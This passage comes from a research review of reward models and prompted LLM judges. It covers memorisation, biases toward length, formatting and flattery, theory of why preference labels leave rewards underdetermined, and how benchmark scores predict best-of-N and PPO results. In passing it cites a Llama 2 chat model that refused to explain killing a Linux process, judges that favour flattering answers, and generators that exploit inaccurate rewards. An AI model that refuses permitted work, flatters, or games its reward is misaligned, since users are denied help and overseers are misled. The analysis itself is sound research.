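In PRISM, differences in length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the reward models' predictions on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The pattern for compliance was similar. The models seem to score long, compliant answers higher by default and to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a short answer or a refusal.

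A second analysis supports this without using a predefined list of features. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair with a few features learned from the data, and used GPT-5 to describe those features in words. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs tended to have very short preferred responses, sometimes of one word. Pairs that the reward models got right whether or not they had trained on them tended to have long, neutral and fully compliant preferred responses.

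This finding is most relevant to new tasks, because a reward model falls back on its defaults when its training examples don't help. A default preference for long answers would make it worse at judging headlines or slogans. However, the evidence comes mainly from PRISM. In Community Alignment, different measures of length give conflicting results, and almost no pairs have one response that refuses and one that complies.

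#### A small model and no prompted judge

In their main experiments, Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, with LoRA. This method leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, here about 2% of the parameters. Earlier work suggests that LoRA memorises less than full training. However, to study memorisation, they made three passes through the data instead of the usual one. The extra passes lowered held-out accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

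A smaller PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model produced strongly correlated memorisation scores and the same leading predictors. Much larger reward models remain untested. The individual scores are noisy because there are only five held-out models per pair.

The study includes no prompted judge, so it can't show whether preference training created the tendency to favour long, compliant answers or whether the base model already had it.

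### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests reliance on style more directly. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the incorrect answer does in its hard pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scalar reward model trained from Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 scored 91.3% on the easy pairs but 41.3% on the hard ones, where it usually preferred the more elaborate but incorrect answer.

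Scalar reward models differ widely in this respect. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives RM-Bench results for many of them, including these:

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork's 2024 data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
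| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The two Gemma models learned from the same preference data and score almost identically, although one is three times the size of the other. Skywork's later V2 collection seems to have helped a great deal, since even a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on it outscores the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on the hard pairs. The base model still matters, as the three V2 models in the table differ by more than 30 points on those pairs.

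### From a tendency in the data to a rule

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) trace some of these preferences to the training data. They examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one response in a pair used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also rewrote the original answers, so both versions went through the same process. Four scalar reward models trained on Skywork data and three prompted judges chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

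A reward model can turn an accurately learned 65.5% tendency into a near-certain choice. If it has learned that structured answers win 65.5% of the time, all else being equal, then under the Bradley–Terry model it should score a structured answer about 0.64 higher than an unstructured one, because σ(0.64) is about 0.655. When two answers differ only in structure, the structured one therefore always scores higher. Best-of-N has the same effect because it selects the highest-scoring answer, however small the margin.

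A strong preference for a surface feature isn't always a mistake. People also tended to prefer the structured rewrites, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

### Prompted judges have shortcuts too

The three prompted judges in the same experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The scalar models chose flattering answers about as often as people did.

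Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 so that the worse answer gained a feature, such as length or attractive formatting, and the better answer lost it. They kept only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label. The table gives the share of each evaluator's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting, so lower is better.

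| Evaluator | Type | Length (%) | Formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Prompted judge | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| o4-mini | Prompted judge | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 41.2 | 22.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar reward model | 22.2 | 46.8 |
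| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar reward model | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Neither prompted judges nor scalar models are reliably better. On average across the study's seven models of each type, length overturned 31.5% of the judges' correct verdicts and 24.6% of the scalar models'. Without the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judges' figure falls to 25.8%, about the same as the scalar models'. Formatting overturned 24.5% of the judges' correct verdicts and 36.2% of the scalar models'.

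The most useful comparison is between the two evaluators based on Qwen3-8B. Skywork's preference training cut the effect of length from 41.2% to 12.5% and left the effect of formatting almost unchanged. This suggests that preference training can reduce a base model's reliance on a shortcut, at least when developers curate the data carefully.

The test probably makes strong prompted judges look better than they are, because one of them decided which pairs to keep. It also counts some random changes of verdict as bias. Across all the features in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct. Qwen3-8B changed 766 from correct to wrong and 303 from wrong to correct, which is clearer evidence of bias.

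*Judging the Judges* (2026) found an even stronger preference for formatting. It gave five prompted judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a small sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Like the bias towards answers with images in Multimodal RewardBench 2, this preference appeared in judges that had not been preference-trained for judging.

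### Searching for disagreements

Rewriting experiments can only test features that researchers have thought of. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search instead for answers that reward models score very differently. They took 1,000 prompts, each with five responses from a pool of 20 language models, and scored them with ten reward models. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they calculated the disagreement between reward models A and B on every pair of responses:

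disagreement = |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

One prompt asks what will happen if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the two responses 0.907 and 0.319, a difference of 0.588. ArmoRM scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a difference of −0.149. The disagreement between the models is the gap between these differences, 0.737. Claude Sonnet 4, the prompted judge, preferred the second response, as ArmoRM did, so ArmoRM won the comparison.

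The ten reward models form 45 pairs. Luo and colleagues took the ten largest disagreements from each pair, 450 in all, and ranked the reward models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Repeating the procedure with other prompts and responses barely changed the ranking.

The ranking is very different from those of fixed benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports benchmark scores for seven of the ten models:

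| Reward model | Place in the competition | Agreement with Claude (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 68.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 65.9 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
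| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9 | 84.1 | 92.8 |

The model with the highest score on both benchmarks came last in the competition, with 24.9%. The competition tests models on their most extreme disagreements, which may be rare. When two reward models prefer different responses, one of them must be wrong, so the average agreement is bound to be close to 50%. The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model would be wrong three times out of four in ordinary use.

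Luo and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to poor generalisation that fixed benchmarks miss. Style may be a better explanation, since the ranking is almost the reverse of the one on RM-Bench, which rewards models for ignoring style. In three of the five cases they describe in detail, Luo and colleagues fault a V2 model for preferring the shorter answer. They criticise the shorter answer about lemmings for not explaining where the myth came from, but it names the Disney film that staged the scene, and the longer answer mainly tells the story more fully.

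Claude's bias toward elaborate answers could have influenced the ranking, but it can't fully explain it, because Claude matched the majority verdict of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 disagreements. The V2 models may have learned to discount presentation so much that they lose when both answers are correct and readers prefer the fuller one.

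## Theory of why preference labels may not determine a reward on new tasks

A reward model that relies on length or formatting can fit its training pairs as well as one that has learned what the annotators wanted. One explanation is that two qualities may always vary together in the pairs, or the pairs may never compare the kinds of output that a new task contains. Adding pairs that fill these gaps could fix that. Another problem arises when a task requires judging one quality but the labels record an overall choice. More labels of the same kind would only describe the overall choice more precisely.

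### Qualities that change together

Suppose a reward model scores an output by its detail and by how well it fits the task:

score = a · detail + b · fit

In every training pair, the preferred output is one unit better on both detail and fit. The score difference is therefore a + b, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this sum. Suppose that on a new task, such as writing headlines, the better output has one unit less detail but one unit more fit. The score difference is then b − a.

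| Weights (a, b) | Probability of the preferred output in training | Probability of the right output on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

All three models have the same loss and would score 100% on held-out pairs like those in training. On headlines, however, the model that uses only fit is always right, while the one that uses only detail is always wrong. Larger weights would lower the training loss, but the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, not on how that sum is divided between detail and fit. A million more pairs of this kind would therefore not show which model is better.

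Real qualities are rarely perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested the milder case of imperfect correlation using UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled pairs with a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained Bradley–Terry models on the text and labels without the ratings. They varied how strongly the two ratings correlated across training sets. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other had a negative correlation.

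| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation (%) | Accuracy, negative correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

The gap between the two tests grows from 4.8 to 9.8 points. Correlated training data can account for only about half of the final gap, because a model trained on uncorrelated ratings also does worse on the second test. When one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, the two qualities partly cancel out, leaving a smaller difference to detect.

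The correlation between the two qualities is 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so they can be correlated strongly enough in ordinary preference data to affect a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the task was possible, but their models lacked informative examples. Enough data would eventually separate the two qualities unless they were perfectly correlated.

### How regularisation and pretraining settle the choice

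When several solutions fit the labels, training still ends with one of them. A common form of regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example, it would favour (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, over the other two solutions, whose squares each add up to 4. This choice uses no information about headlines, and the resulting model can't identify the better headline.

Pretraining also affects the learned reward, because it determines how the base model represents each quality. Suppose one unit of detail changes the hidden state twice as much as one unit of fit. If both weights start at zero, each training step adds twice as much to the weight on detail. That weight then multiplies a change that is also twice as large, so detail has four times the influence of fit. Detail contributes 1.6 points of a two-point score difference in training, and fit contributes 0.4. On the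 headline task, the right output gains 0.4 points for fit but loses 1.6 for detail. It therefore trails by 1.2 points and gets a probability of only 0.23, although the labels never favoured detail over fit.

Experiments with random seeds show that pretraining has this kind of influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each model size, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences with different seeds. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on both summaries and chat. But two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different outputs first out of 16 more than half the time.

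Some of those disagreements probably involved near-ties, which would be harmless. However, reward models that shared a pretraining seed scored each other's top choices higher than reward models with different pretraining seeds did, and the gap remained at the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already found that language models that differed only in their pretraining or fine-tuning seed relied on particular shortcuts to different degrees.

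Reward models built from different model families differ in more recognisable ways. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. They then used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

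Before reward training, the base models already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave these words. When Christian and colleagues trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 pairs from a different dataset largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

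One-word answers to abstract questions are unlike most preference data, so the labels probably give little information about how to score them, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is wrong. The experiment shows that the base model can determine rewards that the labels leave open. It doesn't show that this lowers accuracy, and on some tasks a good base model may favour the right quality.

### Outputs that the training pairs never compare

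Preference labels also don't directly constrain comparisons that annotators never made. Suppose annotators compare photographs of a lighthouse with each other, and paintings of it with each other, but never a photograph with a painting. A reward model scores two photographs 1.0 and 0.2, and two paintings 0.7 and 0.3. Adding 1 to both paintings' scores leaves the differences within the training pairs at 0.8 and 0.4, so the loss stays the same. But both paintings now score higher than both photographs, whereas the better photograph originally scored highest.

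Preference labels also don't determine how scores compare across prompts, because each training pair contains two answers to the same prompt. This is harmless when the evaluator only chooses between answers to one prompt, but it causes problems when someone applies one minimum score to all prompts or takes the median score from several reward models. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero.

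However, reward models can differ by more than a constant. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on the same preferences. A constant would cancel out of the difference between two answers' scores, but those differences also varied substantially across the ten models.

#### Why networks have less freedom than a list of scores

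In practice, a reward model usually can't shift one group's scores independently of the others, because it uses the same parameters for every output. If it learns from photographs that people prefer undistorted faces, it will probably give lower scores to distorted faces in paintings too. Shifting the scores of all paintings requires a feature in the hidden state that identifies paintings. If the hidden states stay fixed, that feature has the same value for both outputs in every training pair, so it cancels out of the training update and its weight stays close to its initial value.

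Shared parameters make the constant less arbitrary, but not necessarily correct. They can also carry over a rule from one task to another where it should not apply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level differs between summaries and creative writing. A model trained only on stories could learn the right length for a story and apply it to summaries.

They also give conditions under which labels do determine preferences between unseen texts. The reward must depend on a limited set of features, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing in the training data. This is much less demanding than comparing every possible text, but the combinations include the type of task, so training data containing only stories would not be enough.

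The third condition is that the people who judge one kind of prompt do not differ in relevant, unrecorded ways from those who judge another. Preference data often violates this condition because users write their own prompts. Medical experts may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could then learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, even when a beginner asks them.

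### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn the idea of coverage into a quantity. They begin by asking when a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences at all. It can do so exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected outputs come independently from two separate distributions. The score is then the logarithm of a ratio:

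r(output) = ln(probability of appearing as the preferred output / probability of appearing as the rejected output)

An output three times as likely to appear on the preferred side as on the rejected side gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. The independence condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails when the rejected output is an edit of the preferred one, as in the story pairs that contrast a human text with a deliberately worsened rewrite.

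If no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, training moves towards the closest one, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data, so comparisons that never occur have no weight. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when no Bradley–Terry model fitted and 2.8 points when one did.

#### The definitions

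The main result assumes that a true score exists, that the reward model is flexible enough to represent it, that scores have a fixed maximum size, and that the training labels follow the true score. The margin of a test pair is the difference between the true scores of its two outputs. When the margin is large, the reward model can misestimate it and still pick the right output. For example, it picks correctly if the margin is 1.5 and its estimate is off by at most 1.

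Connectivity measures whether agreement on the training pairs forces agreement on the test outputs. For any two reward models f and g, it compares how much they disagree in each place:

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of (average squared disagreement about score differences in training pairs) / (average variance of f − g across test outputs for the same prompt)

In the two-feature example, the models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) agree about every training pair but disagree about headlines, so the connectivity is zero. It is also zero for the photographs and paintings if the model can freely shift the scores of one group. Low connectivity can therefore result either from qualities that the training pairs don't separate or from missing comparisons. Connectivity is a worst case over all the models that training could produce, so making the reward model more flexible can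 lower it but never raise it.

#### The accuracy guarantee

With high probability, the following holds for any positive threshold k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity)

D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with more training pairs. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least k and the subtracted term is 0.05. The bound then guarantees an accuracy of at least 85%. If the connectivity were five times lower, the subtracted term would be 0.25 and the guarantee would fall to 65%.

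At zero connectivity, the formula gives no guarantee, but the reward model may still do well. The theorem allows for the worst solution that fits the data, whereas pretraining may lead to a good one. In small synthetic experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Increasing connectivity did not help when the margins were too small.

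#### Four training sets and one test

To test this on real preferences, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear output layer on fixed hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested every model on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Anthropic's HH-RLHF covers helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and SHP comes from Reddit votes.

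| Training set | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

The base model and the number of pairs are the same throughout, so the eight-point range in accuracy must come from the training data. The dataset transfers that Le and colleagues tested lacked this control, because their training sets differed greatly in size. Accuracy here means agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which relabelled the test pairs, so the experiment doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

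Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs both high connectivity and large margins. SHP yields higher accuracy than the two safety-oriented datasets despite having smaller margins, and UltraFeedback yields higher accuracy than SHP despite having lower connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish this conclusion, particularly with two explanatory measures for each. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but yields no higher accuracy.

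The connectivity values are also puzzling. For this test, Pukdee and colleagues use a version of the definition that gives exactly 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. UltraFeedback should therefore have a value close to 1, the highest in the table, but its value is 0.0009, below SHP's. The value depends on the single worst direction among thousands of dimensions, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs, so sampling noise or a rarely used feature may largely determine the result.

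The margins in the table also differ from those in the theorem because they come from the trained models rather than a true score. The accuracies are good evidence that the choice of training set matters, but much weaker evidence that connectivity, as measured here, explains why.

### One label for many qualities

Even if the labels fully determined a reward, that reward could be wrong for the task. Suppose annotators care about detail three times as much as accuracy, and training recovers weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Output A is one unit more detailed than B, and B is one unit more accurate than A. The reward model scores A one point higher, which matches the annotators' preference, but if the task is to find the more accurate output, the correct answer is B. More pairs with the same kind of label would not remove this objective mismatch.

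*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes each choice between two answers as a weighted sum of qualities, with weights that depend on the prompt and the answers. For example, accuracy should outweigh politeness when the question is factual. The label records neither the qualities nor their weights, so if winning answers are usually detailed, a reward model may reward detail even where it is irrelevant.

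They go too far in concluding that Bradley–Terry models suit only qualities that matter everywhere and are visible on the surface, such as style and politeness. A scalar model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it can learn that different prompts call for different qualities. The Skywork scalar model that matched a much larger judge on RMGAP evidently learned to do this for style. The difficulty is greatest when the prompt doesn't reveal the criterion, as when an image evaluator must judge safety but is given only the image and its caption.

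One possible solution is to tell the reward model which quality to judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, in which one group of annotators judged answers for helpfulness and another judged answers to different kinds of prompts for harmlessness. They trained three designs of reward model that took the objective as an input, using a version of the dataset with synthetic labels added for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective.

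When the training data paired each objective only with its usual kind of prompt, all three models scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. They had apparently learned to judge each kind of prompt in one way, regardless of the objective label. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the opposite combinations. Naming the criterion therefore helps a trained model only if it has learned what the name means across different prompts.

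### Objective mismatch in reinforcement learning

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use "objective mismatch" for a different problem. The term comes from robotics and control, where a learned model can predict the environment accurately without being the most useful one for choosing actions. They apply it to the links in RLHF between training the reward model, training the text generator and evaluating the result. The reward can rise while users find the answers worse, although developers often assume that a rising reward means a better generator.

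Their example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, apparently because safety training had made it react to the word. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) defines a closely related failure, in which a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a system optimises it.

In the detail-and-accuracy example, the problem affects even a single comparison, before anyone trains a generator, because the reward model uses a different criterion from the one the task requires. The mismatch that Lambert and Calandra describe is a separate problem, and fixing one would not necessarily fix the other. Their mismatch can occur even when the reward model uses the right criterion, if training pushes the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately.

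### What a written instruction adds

The prompt can give a judge the missing criterion. Telling the judge to choose the more accurate output and ignore detail amounts to setting the weight on detail to zero. Unlike the reward models in the HH-RLHF experiment, the judge doesn't have to learn what the instruction means from preference pairs. Its pretraining data contains words such as "accurate" and "concise" in many contexts, so it may be able to apply them to a kind of output that no preference dataset covers.

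Instructions can also be ambiguous. A prompt that lists detail and fit as criteria without ranking them is consistent with all three sets of weights in the headline example. The judge then has to rely on tendencies from its own training to weigh them, much as a reward model does when the labels are ambiguous.

An instruction also can't give the judge a skill it lacks. Even with Hu and colleagues' detailed criteria, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose between images no better than chance. Verdict accuracy can hide weaker forms of this problem because a guess between two answers is right about half the time. If a judge can assess 60 of 100 pairs correctly and guesses on the other 40, it will get about 80 right, and about a quarter of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

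Wang and colleagues looked for correct verdicts with flawed explanations by comparing judges' explanations with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3. They classed the explanation as flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one of their examples, an evaluator picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and calls both factually correct. The human annotator had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

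These percentages probably overstate the lack of skill, because an explanation counted as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human one, and a judge can have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the explanations. In a check on 49 explanations, it agreed with hand-made labels 80% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured overlap. Wang and colleagues respond to the problem by training evaluators on human critiques.

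Some criteria are hard to write down. According to Lambert, learning from human feedback is appealing because people have preferences they can't fully express. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that criteria fixed in advance work for tasks with clear rules, such as checking the syntax of a database query, but not for role-play or open conversation, where the important qualities change from one exchange to the next.

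Preference pairs have an advantage in such cases because annotators can recognise a better output without explaining why it is better. Fein and colleagues' Reddit experiment fits this account. The best judge still did worse than the reward model trained on the forum's stories, even though some of the judge prompts described the forum's taste.

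## Results when the evaluator selects or trains outputs

Developers use evaluators to select outputs and to train generators, and pairwise accuracy doesn't fully measure how well an evaluator does either. In best-of-N selection, the evaluator has to find the best of several outputs from one generator. In training, its judgements change the generator, which may then produce outputs unlike any in the benchmark. In an image experiment, prompted judges with higher benchmark accuracy also picked better outputs, but the experiment included no preference-trained reward models. The evidence on reward models comes mainly from chat, mathematics and code.

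### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether accuracy on a benchmark predicts results in training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 blind comparisons in which Chatbot Arena users compared chatbot answers. The correctness part uses existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. For each prompt in this part, a language model wrote 32 answers, and the evaluator must tell right answers from wrong ones.

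The last column of the table comes from the training experiment, which included only reward models.

| Evaluator | Type | Human preference (%) | Correctness (%) | Arena score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of judges | Prompted judges | 68.6 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 67.3 | 68 | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
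| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Reward model | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

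The ensemble of judges beat the best reward model by only two points on human preference. Always choosing the longer answer scored 59.8%, beating three of the nine reward models. On correctness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-RM-70B were almost level overall, but Claude did better on mathematics (86% against 79%) and worse on code (54% against 68%). Claude's average fell from 68% to 59% with a different judge prompt.

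In the training experiment, Frick and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers to a prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a preference pair, and one picked at random from the same ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, and Chatbot Arena users compared the copies blind.

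The untrained Llama scored 1178. The best trained copy scored 38 points higher, so it would win about 55% of votes against the original. Four copies scored slightly below the original, but by less than the margin of error. Whether training helped therefore depended largely on the choice of reward model. The reward model's size was not a reliable guide, since the copy trained with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron came last.

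#### Which measures predicted the votes

Pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted the Arena scores. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the benchmark's 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value, probably because all the answers in the training experiment came from one Llama model. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

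Nine reward models are too few to establish any of this firmly. In the table, human-preference accuracy correlates at about 0.71 with the Arena scores, but the correlation falls to about 0.28 without the two Athene models, which come from the same developer. The experiment also used no prompted judge for training, so it can't show whether the ensemble's two-point lead would have produced a better model.

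### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between benchmark scores and usefulness with far more reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five, the evaluator must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
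|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Scalar reward model | Scalar reward model | Prompted judge | Prompted judge |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 44.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 61.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

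The best scalar model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on everything except mathematics, where Gemini leads by 12 points. The judges' safety scores may be too low because their providers' content filters could have blocked some requests.

The scalar models' lead on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question asked, probably comes largely from their training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet undergone preference training. A version trained on Skywork's preference data scored 93.7% on Focus, and one trained on Tulu's scored 71.3%. On factuality, the model trained on Tulu's data scored higher, 74.3% to 62.9%.

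#### Best-of-N

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests other than RewardBench 2. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. A higher RewardBench 2 score therefore suggests that a reward model will choose better answers in best-of-N selection.

The correlation partly reflects how widely the reward models vary in quality, since it is easier to predict that a good evaluator will beat a very poor one than to predict which of two good ones will do better. The generator was also deliberately weak. Stronger generators got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of evaluator mattered less. Most of the seven tests have checkable answers, so the result may not extend to stories or other work that depends on taste.

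#### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before PPO, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
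|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, with familiar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately poor versions of these | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with unfamiliar training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The two right-hand columns cover different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

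The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points in benchmark score, but the generators trained on them with PPO differed by only 1.2 points. A very inaccurate reward model made the generator worse, but beyond a moderate level of accuracy, a more accurate reward model produced no visible improvement. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet training with them improved the generator by at most 2.3 points.

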